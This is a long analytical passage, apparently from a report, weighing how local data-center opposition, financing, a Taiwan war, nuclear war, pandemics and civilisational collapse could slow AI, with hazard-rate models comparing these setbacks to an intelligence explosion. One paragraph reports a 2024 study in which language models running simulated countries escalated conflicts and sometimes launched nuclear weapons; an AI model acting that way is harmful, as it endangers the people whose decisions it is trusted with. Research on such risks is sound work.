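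Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Q1 2026* (2026) by Data Center Watch, which sells reports on the political risks of data centers. That roughly matched the whole of 2025. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first quarter (Fortune, 2026). In the second quarter, opponents blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion (TechSpot, *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*, 2026).

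This fall by about half need not mean that opposition weakened. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes state and local governments restricting data centers before any developer has proposed one, and a count of blocked projects leaves out those that were never proposed. The totals also overstate the effect of opposition, because they count a project that opened six months late together with one that the developer abandoned. In February the research firm Sightline knew of only nine cancelled projects, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

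Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that on 3 November voters decided 41 local measures on data centers and favoured restriction in all but one. More than half the measures were in Ohio, where some towns banned all data centers and others only those using more than 25 megawatts. In *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2026) gives a wider count, in which voters rejected data centers in 46 of 47 referenda. Local measures usually reach the ballot where feeling is already strong, so these margins probably exaggerate national opposition, but the polls also show opposition.

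Democrats won both houses of Congress on the same day, and promised tougher regulation of AI. They also won Texas, one of the states with the most planned data centers. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, had urged her opponent to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that James Talarico, the senator-elect, wants to end a tax exemption for data centers whose cost is approaching $3.3 billion. People vote for governors and senators for many reasons, so these results are weaker evidence than the referenda, but they matter because the winners can now act. Greg Abbott, the defeated Republican governor of Texas, had himself ordered an audit that is delaying connections to the state's electric grid by months.

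The industry is nevertheless building faster than ever. Davis and Olson report that the research firm SemiAnalysis expects it to add more than 50 gigawatts of capacity in the United States in 2027. Nearly half of that is at an advanced stage of construction, and developers have signed leases worth $1 trillion. New York's order has delayed almost one gigawatt, or about 2 per cent of the capacity expected in 2027. Only 1.4 per cent of existing data-centre space in the main American markets was vacant in the first half of 2026, according to the property firm CBRE (Vincent, 2026).

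Most moratoria exempt projects under construction, so Brookings, a think tank, expects them not to slow the industry nationally. A gigawatt-scale site also takes about two years to build, so companies had started building most of the capacity due in 2027 before the November vote. If the new officials keep their promises, the effect on new capacity should appear from late 2028.

Opposition may also be limited because some of it concerns problems that developers can pay to fix. People who object to higher electricity bills may stop objecting if a developer pays for its own power station, and Népszava reports that more companies are offering to pay for grids and water systems. Such offers would not address the concerns of people who fear that AI will escape human control.

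### How much delay a loss causes

When capacity is growing exponentially, a large loss can cause a short delay. Suppose capacity multiplies by G every year and opponents remove a fraction f of it. The remaining share is 1 − f. Growth makes up the loss after d years, when G^d × (1 − f) = 1. Taking logarithms gives:

delay in years = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln G

If capacity doubles every year (G = 2) and opponents remove 30 per cent of it, the delay is 0.357/0.693 years, or about six months. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's figure, the delay is less than five months.

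A loss of 30 per cent is a high estimate of what opponents can cause. Sightline estimated in February that 30 to 50 per cent of the capacity due in 2026 might arrive late, according to Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion*. But this capacity would be delayed rather than lost, and power shortages cause part of the delay.

Measured by money, the loss so far appears smaller. In the first half of 2026 opponents blocked or delayed projects worth about $198 billion. Industrial Info Resources, which tracks construction, counts $2.48 trillion of American data centers due to break ground between 2026 and 2028. Even if every delayed project were lost, the total would fall by 8 per cent, which would set back the growth of AI computing by about six weeks. If opponents kept up the same pace for all three years, they would remove 48 per cent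 of the total and set growth back by about 11 months.

Estimates made after the election are similar. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites one estimate that 41 per cent of planned capacity is in states backing a pause, and another that half of all proposed additions are vulnerable to stricter local scrutiny. Losing half of the additions would delay growth by one year if capacity then went back to doubling annually.

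The conclusion depends on that last condition. A lower growth rate does more harm than a single loss because the gap it creates widens every year. The table shows how long capacity would take to reach 32 times its present level.

| Path of computing capacity | Years to reach 32 times today's level | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 5 | None |
| Loses 30% once, then doubles every year | 5.5 | 6 months |
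| Loses 50% once, then doubles every year | 6 | 1 year |
| Grows 70% a year | 6.5 | 1.5 years |
| Grows 50% a year | 8.5 | 3.5 years |
| Grows 15% a year | 25 | 20 years |

If opponents blocked 30 per cent of every year's additions, and companies could expand only in proportion to what they already had, AI computing would grow by 70 per cent a year. The 30 per cent loss would then cause three times as much delay as it does when companies lose it only once.

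For the delay of decades that Klee predicted, AI computing would have to grow by only about 15 per cent a year. Chips alone improve by 49 per cent a year for the same money, so spending on them would have to fall by about 23 per cent every year to slow growth that much. Local bans alone are very unlikely to do this. A long slump in investment might, especially if falling sales led chipmakers to cut the research that improves chips.

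### The money

Local opponents stop some of the industry's planned projects, but investors and lenders decide how fast those plans grow. Industrial Info Resources reports that four companies expected to spend about $710 billion on American data centers in 2026, nearly double what they spent in 2025.

Shares fell sharply on 5 November, two days after the election. In the week to 20 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq index dropped 10 per cent, its worst week since March 2020. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time that week. They rose 17 per cent on the first day but closed the next day near their offer price, according to NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026). Croucher's *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (2026) puts the week's fall in the value of Nasdaq companies at over $4 trillion. The chipmaker Nvidia lost 23 per cent of its value, even though it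 had just reported that its revenue had more than doubled in a year.

President Trump blamed the first fall on the Democrats' victories. MacCarthy and Klaus say this rewrites history, because AI shares were already falling before the election. On 14 October the research firm Gartner had estimated that by 2030 the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, then fell 17 per cent.

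Doubts about revenue came first in that sequence, but politics may still have had an effect. Investors could read the polls in October, and the election may have deepened a fall that had other causes. NPR also mentions the Federal Reserve's first interest-rate rise in over three years and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in a personal scandal. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November and share prices recovered somewhat, which suggests that some of the selling was panic.

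Politics and weak revenue are also hard to separate because each makes the other worse. A company that has borrowed to build must keep paying interest while a court or a county holds up its site, as utilities with half-built reactors once had to. The chips it has ordered lose value while they wait for a building, since the same money would buy 49 per cent more performance a year later. Lenders who expect such delays will charge more, which will make some projects unprofitable.

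Gartner's figures may overstate the industry's problem, because data centers that open in 2029 should keep earning after 2030. But chips become outdated within a few years, so the later revenue still has to come soon. The wider economy has not yet benefited much. The Bank of England, which MacCarthy and Klaus quote, estimates that AI has added 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth since early 2024.

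The European Central Bank warned in November that most of the big American cloud companies were spending more on AI than the cash they earned from their operations. They are borrowing to cover the gap, and some of the debt doesn't appear on their balance sheets. Croucher reports that the bank thinks creditors could lose money through overbuilding even if AI transforms the economy. The bank acknowledges that the companies' profits have so far broadly kept up with expectations.

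The bank cites forecasts that America's biggest technology companies will have spent about $5.5 trillion by 2030. If that total covers 2026 to 2030 and spending in 2026 is $710 billion, spending would grow by only about 22 per cent a year. With chips improving by 49 per cent a year, new compute would grow about 1.8-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and a 32-fold rise would take two years longer. The figures come from different sources and don't cover exactly the same spending, so this estimate is rough. But the forecasts imply a longer delay than almost anything local opponents have achieved, even without a crash.

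Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic's building plans as a test case in August and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. Interest rates have risen since, and Anthropic cut the valuation it was seeking from $2 trillion to between $1.3 and $1.5 trillion before its initial public offering, which was still the largest in history. Higher financing costs have not yet caused a visible slowdown, but signed leases would keep construction going for some time after new investment stopped.

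The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s shows how a crash can ruin investors without destroying what they paid for. Croucher cites Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond research on how spending on networks soared and many companies then went bankrupt. Demand eventually grew enough to bring the networks into use. An AI crash would also leave buildings and power lines that later owners could use, but the chips would age much faster than optical fibre does, so recovery would need more new money than it did in telecommunications.

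### Building somewhere else

Developers who meet opposition can try another county or state. Vincent reports CBRE figures showing that Atlanta has overtaken Northern Virginia, long the centre of the industry, as the American market with the most data-centre construction. Moving will be harder if restrictions spread to most of the states with enough electricity.

China lacks the chips to take over from the United States soon. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI. China also lacks the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, its output would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

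American policy could change this. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If building stopped in the United States, such exports would become more tempting, because Nvidia would need other customers for the chips Americans could not install.

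American companies could also build in friendly countries with plenty of power. They would need export licences and permits, and a large site would still take about two years to finish. Governments in several parts of the world have already imposed their own moratoria. A complete halt to American construction would therefore probably delay the growth of compute by roughly two years while building moved abroad. If the countries with suitable sites joined the halt, the delay could last much longer.

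### Progress without new chips

Developers can also get more from the chips they have by improving their methods. If methods for language models improve as fast as Barnett's figure for image recognition, they multiply each chip's useful output by about 2.5 a year. Together, new chips and better methods would then multiply total useful output by about 6.3 a year. If the supply of chips stopped growing but methods kept improving at the same rate, total output would still multiply by about 2.5 a year, which is half as many doublings.

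AI methods would probably improve more slowly, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. But according to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has been falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Savings of that size would free many chips for experiments, unless customers used more AI as it got cheaper.

MacCarthy and Klaus think existing models are good enough for almost all business uses, and that companies train ever larger ones mainly because each fears falling behind its rivals. In their view, if new computing capacity became scarce and expensive, this could push companies to abandon the race and use their chips to serve customers, which is how they earn money.

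That is plausible for a company that sees AI mainly as a product. It is less plausible for one whose models already speed up its own research, as METR found at Anthropic, because taking chips away from research would slow its future progress. The leading developers could also expand without any new building. They use only part of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI thinks the share held by OpenAI and Anthropic could grow significantly in the next few years. If building slowed, they could outbid other users for existing capacity, so the slowdown might affect the most advanced AI less than the rest of the industry.

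An intelligence explosion driven by software would depend even less on construction. If r is above 1 in the ideas equation, AI can improve itself fast enough to sustain the explosion on a fixed stock of chips. A ban on new data centers would leave fewer chips for experiments but would not stop the explosion. To prevent it, governments would have to limit how companies use the chips they already own, and November's ballot measures restricted only what developers may build.

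## Self-inflicted collapse and the chance of recovery

Voters and lenders can slow the growth of AI computing, but a war could cut off the supply of new chips within days. The mildest outcome is a sectoral halt, in which a shock sets computing back by some years while the rest of industry carries on. In a collapse followed by recovery, people lose the ability to make most industrial goods and their descendants regain it, so progress is delayed, perhaps by centuries or millennia. In a collapse without recovery, technology never returns to its present level.

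### A war over Taiwan

Taiwan makes 62 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips, which do calculations, according to Bloomberg Economics (2026). The Taiwanese company TSMC earns 70 per cent of the revenue of all foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies have designed. Nvidia and its American rival AMD depend on TSMC. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it delivers a few dozen a year.

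Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would leave world output 9.6 per cent lower after a year, a loss of about $10.6 trillion. Output would fall by 6.6 per cent in the United States, 11 per cent in China and 23 per cent in South Korea. *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (Chatham House, 2026) cites a Bloomberg forecast that a Chinese blockade without a war would reduce world output by 5 per cent, similar to the financial crisis of 2008–09.

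The war estimate relies heavily on the assumption that industries short of chips cut their output in proportion. Stockpiles would reduce the loss, but if every industry that uses chips stopped completely, world output would fall by more than 15 per cent. The model also assumes that neither side attacks the other's homeland or uses nuclear weapons. Under these assumptions, the war would cause a very deep depression, but most of the world's farms and power grids would keep working. Bloomberg Economics considers the probability of an invasion low for now but rising.

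Replacing the lost chips would be slow. Chatham House says companies cannot easily stockpile chips as they do oil, and those that change supplier must alter their software and go through certification. Building new factories takes longer. TSMC announced its first plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, even with its own engineers and open sea lanes. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts calculate in the Bloomberg Economics report that losing Taiwan's chips would put up to 1.9 million German cars at risk in 2026 and about 1 million in 2030, so four years of planned expansion in America and Europe would remove only about half of that risk.

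Suppose the supply of AI chips took five years to recover, and companies kept using the ones they had. By the rough figures in the previous section, new chips and better methods together multiply useful output by about 6.3 a year, and better methods alone by about 2.5. Five years of better methods alone would bring about as much progress as two and a half normal years, leaving AI about two and a half years behind. If methods also stalled because researchers had too few chips to test them on, the delay would be the full five years, or longer if many old chips wore out.

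### Nuclear war and engineered pandemics

A nuclear war would kill first by blast, fire and radiation. The notes to *What We Owe the Future* cite an estimate of 51 million deaths in an all-out war between Russia and NATO with current arsenals, and other studies that put the toll in the United States alone at tens to hundreds of millions. Hunger could then kill many more, because smoke from burning cities might rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight for years and shorten growing seasons across the Northern Hemisphere. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* puts the casualties of a full-scale war at more than five billion.

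Scientists have argued about this "nuclear winter" since the 1980s. The cooling depends on how much of each city burns and how high the soot climbs, and MacAskill notes that it is considerably smaller in some models. Even in a severe nuclear winter, some countries would have food to spare. Australian farms produce about six times as many calories as the country's people eat, and New Zealand farms about four times as many, though both countries would have to farm without much of their imported fuel.

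An engineered pandemic would kill the people who run machines but leave the machines intact. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans and about a tenth of humanity, with little lasting harm to European technology, according to *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video script by A Happier World. But modern cities, unlike most medieval villages, do not grow their own food. An engineered pandemic could also be deadlier than any past plague, because a designer might combine traits that seldom occur together in nature, such as high lethality and a long period of spread without symptoms.

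Nobody knows how many deaths would make industry collapse. An expert told Luisa Rodriguez, who studied the question for the Forethought Foundation, that some specialists expect the economy to fail if 40 per cent of people die or stop working. She could not find a written source for this. She thought that even if half of humanity died, the remaining four billion would keep food, water and power systems running in at least some regions.

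Published probabilities for these disasters are mostly informed guesses, and *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the research, stresses how uncertain the methods are. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gave his own estimate of the chance that each disaster would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on short-term questions) debated the risks, then estimated how likely each was to kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100.

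| Who estimated | Event | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe within a century | 0.1% | About 3% |
| Superforecasters (median) | A tenth of humanity dies by 2100 | 4% | 0.8% |
| Specialists (median) | A tenth of humanity dies by 2100 | 8% | 3% |

Ord ranks pandemics far above nuclear war, while both groups in the tournament rank them below it. This is partly because the questions differ, as a nuclear war could kill a tenth of humanity and still leave plenty of people able to rebuild. But the superforecasters also thought nuclear war was the more likely cause of extinction, so the different questions do not fully explain the disagreement. Neither question is quite about collapse. Ladish (2020), in *Update on civilizational collapse research*, addressed it more directly, arguing that several scenarios each have more than a 1 per cent chance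 of causing a collapse within a century.

History is only a weak check on such numbers. The world has gone 77 years without a nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. If the risk had been a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding war for that long would have been 46 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would have been 93 per cent. The record fits either rate reasonably well, yet the first implies a 63 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next hundred years and the second only 10 per cent.

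### Kemp's Goliaths

Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks the danger begins inside societies. His book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) covers the rise and fall of more than 400 societies over 5,000 years. He told the *Guardian* that "self-termination is most likely" for today's civilisation (Carrington, 2025, *‘Self-termination is most likely’*). According to a *New York Times* headline listed in the encyclopedia entry *Goliath's Curse*, the book estimates the chance of an apocalypse at one in three. The two statements agree only if "most likely" means more likely than any other single outcome.

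Kemp defines a Goliath as a set of hierarchies that control people's labour and energy by domination. *The people's history of collapse*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains how one forms. A village comes to depend on a resource that people can see, steal and store, such as grain or smoked fish. The family with the largest store can feed armed men. Its neighbours have nowhere else to go, so they obey, and the family's children inherit its position. As rulers take a growing share, the population becomes poorer and the elite more divided, until the society collapses under a drought or an invasion that it would once have survived.

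Rome followed this path on a large scale. Conquest paid for low taxes and much corruption, but eventually the remaining neighbours were too poor to be worth conquering or too strong to beat. The rich went on enriching themselves while everyone else got poorer, and the weakened empire could not keep invaders out.

Kemp argues that collapse was often good for ordinary people. Archaeologists have found that people grew taller and healthier after the Bronze Age empires fell. Rome was a partial exception, because many of its provinces had come to depend on distant markets for basic goods. Modern societies depend on such markets far more than Roman ones did, and Kemp does not expect the next collapse to be benign. NDIAS's *EHUM Talk* (2023), a summary of one of his lectures, describes the benefits of collapse as "set to change in the future".

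The best reply to Kemp is that a state can fall without losing its technology. Roman, in *Theories and Models*, gives the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid, significant loss of social and political complexity. The Soviet Union's fall in 1991 fits that definition, but its power stations kept running. Technology can even improve after a collapse. According to Robert Wright's book *Nonzero*, cited by a commenter on *Why safety is not safe*, the centuries after Rome fell brought better ploughs and harnesses, nailed horseshoes and much wider use of water wheels. Kemp's record of fallen states is therefore a poor guide to how likely a whole civilisation is to lose its industry, which has never happened.

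The world economy also looks more resilient in recent decades than Kemp's pattern suggests. In one World Bank series that MacAskill cites, world output has fallen six times since 1960 and has always passed its previous peak within two years. There is also little evidence about ordinary lives. Peace Magazine's *Goliath’s Curse* (2026) notes that Kemp knows that 99.99 per cent of the people of those millennia are missing from the historical record.

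Kemp can answer that states now depend on one another and might fall together, as the late Bronze Age empires did when they could no longer trade for food and tin. Manheim similarly argues that a certain kind of complexity creates fragility and can itself be a source of catastrophic risk. But a collapse of trade would have to be extraordinarily deep and long for every country to lose the knowledge of how to run a power station. Political decay seems more dangerous for what it might set off than in itself, because a failing government with nuclear weapons could start a war, and a weak one could mishandle a pandemic.

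### Whether survivors could rebuild

Rodriguez first asked whether a collapse would lead to extinction within about a generation. She thought extinction exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity died and very unlikely if 90 per cent did, even with a nuclear winter. If 99.99 per cent died, leaving 800,000 people, she still thought it fairly unlikely. She put the point at which extinction became more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

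Rodriguez's reasoning depends on survivors living in many separate groups. Suppose eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it rises to 45 per cent. Rodriguez acknowledges that the calculation treats each group's fate as independent. A single volcanic winter or a lingering disease could strike them all.

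Survivors would also need to know how to get food. The Franklin expedition, more than 100 well-equipped men, died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. Most office workers might do no better. But Rodriguez estimates that between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, and leftover supplies could feed the other survivors for one to ten years while they learned.

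MacAskill expects survivors to rebuild industry as well. If 99 per cent of people died, 80 million would remain, about as many as lived in 2500 BC, and they would have tools and books that people in the Bronze Age lacked. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect. He was healthy at 20 kilograms when he was six but would die if he dropped to that weight now, and a society that shrinks to a given size may likewise cope worse than one that grew to it.

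His example of fast recovery is Hiroshima, which regained its population within about a decade of the atomic bomb. Within days of the bombing, some people withdrew money on trust at the Bank of Japan's branch, because most account records had burned. But Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan, while survivors of a worldwide collapse would have no outside help.

In his chapter for the book *How Worlds Collapse*, Haydn Belfield considers both extinction and unrecoverable collapse unlikely, though he doesn't rule them out. He is more concerned about which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world. A civilisation that regained all its technology under a permanent tyranny would have recovered only in the narrow, technological sense.

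In *How long until recovery after collapse*, Florian Jehn estimates how long recovery would take if people fell back to hunting and gathering. He allows roughly 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to build complex agrarian states and 500 to industrialise, or about 5,000 years in total, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. These are typical times under good conditions for societies that had no written knowledge from an earlier industrial civilisation. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80 to 25 per cent in 50 years by using technology that other countries had already developed. Survivors would have nobody to buy machines from, but they would know which machines were possible.

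### Metal, books and coal

Some early commenters on rwallace's essay feared that a second industrial revolution would be impossible, because miners have already taken the ores near the surface and people without modern machinery could not reach what remains. Others answered that ruins would make better ore than any natural rock, since a fallen skyscraper is full of refined steel. The pessimists replied that use scatters metal, which is why hardly anyone mines landfills today.

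The optimists have the stronger case on common metals. Cars, bridges and buildings hold metal in large pieces, and scrap dealers already make a living from them. If 1 per cent of humanity survived, there would be a hundred times as much metal per person as there is now. Much of the exposed steel would rust away over the following centuries, so less would be left if recovery were slow.

Knowledge is likely to survive too. In his notes, MacAskill counts at least 230,000 libraries in countries without a mutual-defence alliance with a nuclear power. But books are a poor substitute for practice in skilled trades, and a small population may lose techniques faster than it can relearn them. Surviving objects would help people recover some of these techniques. Toolmakers needed centuries to produce an accurate metal screw, but a survivor who finds one can use it to cut more.

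Energy is harder to replace, and melting scrap takes a lot of it. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a handbook on rebuilding civilisation, told 80,000 Hours that people have already extracted the easily accessible oil, so a second industrial revolution would have to take a different path. Dartnell found that reindustrialising without fossil fuels would be difficult, which MacAskill (2022) called unfortunate. A Happier World goes further, saying that 80 million people would find it incredibly hard to industrialise if coal became hard to reach.

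*Irrecoverable collapse*, another forum essay, mentions charcoal as a possible substitute but doesn't settle whether it would work. A rough calculation is encouraging. The world has about four billion hectares of forest, or 50 hectares for each of 80 million survivors. If each hectare grew a tonne of dry wood a year and people could collect a twentieth of it, each person would have 2.5 tonnes a year, with about as much energy as 1.7 tonnes of coal. That is slightly more coal than British mines produced per person in 1800.

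The total amount of fuel may therefore matter less than the work of gathering it. One mine can supply a town, whereas woodcutters must spread over a wide area and haul every load home. Turning wood into charcoal for smelting also wastes more than half its energy. And if the population grew back to 800 million before it found another source, each person would have only a tenth as much forest. Water power would help only in places with suitable rivers.

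The step from farming to industry is the least certain part of rebuilding. Jehn is less confident than MacAskill that survivors would return to farming, because modern humans existed for nearly 200,000 years before they took it up. But survivors would still have domesticated crops, and millions of them would know how to grow them. Complex agrarian states arose independently in several parts of the world, whereas industry began only once, in Britain, with plenty of cheap coal, and historians still disagree about why. One case is too little evidence to say whether industrializing again would take two centuries or ten thousand years.

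### How AI and collapse affect each other

AI could make a collapse more likely long before any intelligence explosion. The most direct evidence comes from biology. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent without advanced AI help, and 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. AI had already reached that level in tests that year. But an epidemic of that size is far from a collapse, and solving problems on a test is easier than growing a virus, so the risk of a collapse may not rise fivefold.

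The same experts thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. If AI companies protected their models against misuse and firms that sell synthetic DNA had to screen orders and customers, their estimate fell to 0.4 per cent. AI can also help researchers spot a new pathogen and design vaccines against it, though people would still have to test and manufacture the vaccines.

The evidence on war is weaker. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of simulated countries and found that all of them tended to escalate conflicts and in rare cases launched nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, and no government had trained them for the job. Competition over AI may be the larger danger. If a government believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage from an intelligence explosion, it might attack first, and Taiwan's chip factories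 would be an obvious target.

There is some evidence that AI can ease the political divisions that worry Kemp. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that discussion groups in Britain usually preferred an AI mediator's statements of common ground to those written by human mediators, and that the groups were less divided afterwards. However, the participants had agreed to take part in a calm discussion, and a government could use similar systems to inflame its opponents' quarrels.

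Klotz (2026) argues more sweepingly in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that creates existential threats to its own species, and that even a well-behaved artificial version would inherit this flaw. He points out that horseshoe crabs have lasted about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, but this compares a group of related species with a single one. The comparison is also weak evidence about the next century, in which intelligence is both the source of engineered viruses and the only means of making a vaccine.

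A collapse would halt AI development while it lasted because survivors could not make new chips, though they might keep some old ones running. A computer with a downloaded AI model and a salvaged solar panel could answer a farmer's questions about seed or a mechanic's about a pump, which a library cannot do. The hardware would fail eventually, perhaps after a few decades, but it would be available during the years when survivors most needed to learn.

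## Comparing the risks by likelihood, permanence and loss

A collapse that destroyed the chip factories would prevent an intelligence explosion while it lasted. An explosion would end any stagnation caused by a shortage of human researchers. The chance of each outcome therefore depends on whether another happens first. Statisticians face the same problem when they study causes of death. Fewer people die of cancer in a town where many die young of heart disease, even if cancer is just as dangerous there.

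### Which outcome comes first

A simple model gives each outcome a hazard rate, the chance per year that it happens if none of them has happened yet. Let e be the rate for an explosion, s for stagnation and c for collapse. If the rates never change, then:

chance that the explosion comes first = e / (e + s + c)

If the rates are constant, the relative odds of the outcomes don't depend on the year in which one of them happens.

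Suppose, using invented figures, that the yearly rates are 5 per cent for an explosion, 1 per cent for stagnation and 0.5 per cent for collapse. The explosion then comes first in 5/6.5 of cases, or 77 per cent, stagnation in 15 per cent and collapse in 8 per cent. These percentages apply however long the first event takes to arrive. After 15 years, the chance that an explosion has come first is 48 per cent, and the chance that none of the three has happened is 38 per cent.

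Stagnation has no obvious starting date. In this model, it begins when progress has slowed so much that AI will not become able to improve itself unless something revives research. A very long ban on advanced AI could have the same effect.

### Permanence and the break-even point

A stagnation or collapse that ends only postpones the future. Suppose one in ten is permanent. Together they come first in 23 per cent of cases, so they lose the future in about 2.3 per cent. If an explosion that ends in catastrophe loses just as much, the explosion is the greater risk whenever it ends that way more than about 3 per cent of the time (0.77 × 3% = 2.3%). With q for the share of stagnations and collapses that are permanent, the general rule is:

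break-even chance of catastrophe = q × (s + c) / e

| Change to the example | Explosion comes first | Break-even chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 3% |
| Explosion rate is 20% a year | 93% | 0.75% |
| Explosion rate is 1% a year | 40% | 15% |
| Stagnation rate is 5% a year | 48% | 11% |
| Half of stagnations and collapses are permanent | 77% | 15% |
| Explosion rate is 1% and half are permanent | 40% | 75% |

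Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe would rank it as the greater risk in the first two rows and the lesser risk in the other four. At 30 per cent, they would rank it as the greater risk in every row except the last, where advanced AI is distant and setbacks are often permanent.

One in ten is probably too high for q, since recovery from either setback seems likely in the end. If only one setback in a hundred were permanent, the break-even point would fall to 0.3 per cent. The race would also start again after a recovery. With q at one in ten and the same rates each time, an explosion would eventually happen in 97 per cent of cases, but the break-even point would stay at 3 per cent because there would also be more chances for a permanent setback.

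The model also treats all permanent losses as equal. A permanent stagnation would leave people alive, perhaps with good lives, so many would consider it much less bad than extinction, which lowers the break-even point further. The break-even point would rise for anyone who thinks that machines could replace humanity and have a future worth having.

### A chain of ten probabilities

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives the most detailed published estimate of how likely outside events are to stop AI. It was an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. The paper defines transformative AI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than a human would cost. It lists ten conditions that must be met by 2043, five of which are about avoiding events that would derail AI development.

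| Possible derailment | Chance of avoiding it | Their main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% | Governments would react to threatened jobs and to the danger to national security |
| Delay caused by AI | 90% | An early, expensive AGI might itself advise people to slow down |
| War | 70% | They saw a 40% chance of severe war by 2042, and a 75% chance that such a war would delay AI for long enough |
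| Pandemic | 90% | Engineered pandemics get likelier as biotechnology becomes more accessible |
| Depression | 95% | The chance of one in 20 years is about 10%, and half would cause enough delay |

The five probabilities multiply to about 38 per cent, which leaves a 62 per cent chance that something derails a project otherwise on course. Over 20 years, that is nearly 5 per cent a year, more than three times the combined rate for stagnation and collapse in the example above. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders counted any delay past 2043 as a derailment. A war that delayed AI from 2041 to 2046 would count, though it would hardly matter on a scale of centuries.

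Most of their pessimism came from the other five steps: better algorithms, faster learning, cheap computation, cheap robots, and enough chips and power. They put the chance of all five happening at about 1 per cent, and the derailments reduced this to 0.4 per cent.

Multiplying many probabilities nearly always gives a small number. In the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a commenter called its argument "very unnecessarily conjunctive". He compared it to saying that the sum of five random quantities has a 1 in 32 chance of exceeding its average, as if each of the five had to exceed its own average. The right answer is 1 in 2, since a high value for one can make up for a low value for another. Similarly, much better algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips.

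Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had not treated the steps as independent. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, and some would have been far lower without that assumption. This is a good answer to the charge that they ignored correlation, but a weaker one to the point about substitution, because a step that an advance elsewhere can make unnecessary should not be in the chain at all. Their treatment of war has a related problem, since they attributed most of the danger to Taiwan's dominance of chipmaking, but a world that had built enough factories for transformative AI would probably depend on Taiwan much less.

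The list also omits shocks that speed AI up, such as an arms race or an investment boom. If these had even a 3 per cent chance of putting AI back on course by 2043, the total would rise from 0.4 to more than 3 per cent.

An investment boom followed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that if Nvidia's data-centre revenue kept growing by 50 per cent a year, it would reach $36 trillion in 2042, and they said this felt "aggressive". On that path, data-centre revenue in 2026 would be about $55 billion. In November 2026, Xinhua reported that Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in a single quarter, about 93 per cent of it from data centres. At that rate, the company is about five years ahead of the path. Higher prices explain some of this, and nobody knows whether such growth can continue for another 16 years.

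None of the five derailments has happened so far. That is weak evidence against their estimated probabilities, because with a risk of 5 per cent a year, the chance of getting through the first three and a half years was about 84 per cent.

Other forecasters now give much higher odds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May in which the median expert gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100. If it did arrive, the median expert saw a 25 per cent chance that it would come by 2039 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. These figures imply overall chances of roughly 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050. The institute's definition of AGI is easier to meet, since it excludes physical work and allows AI to cost five times as much as a person, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

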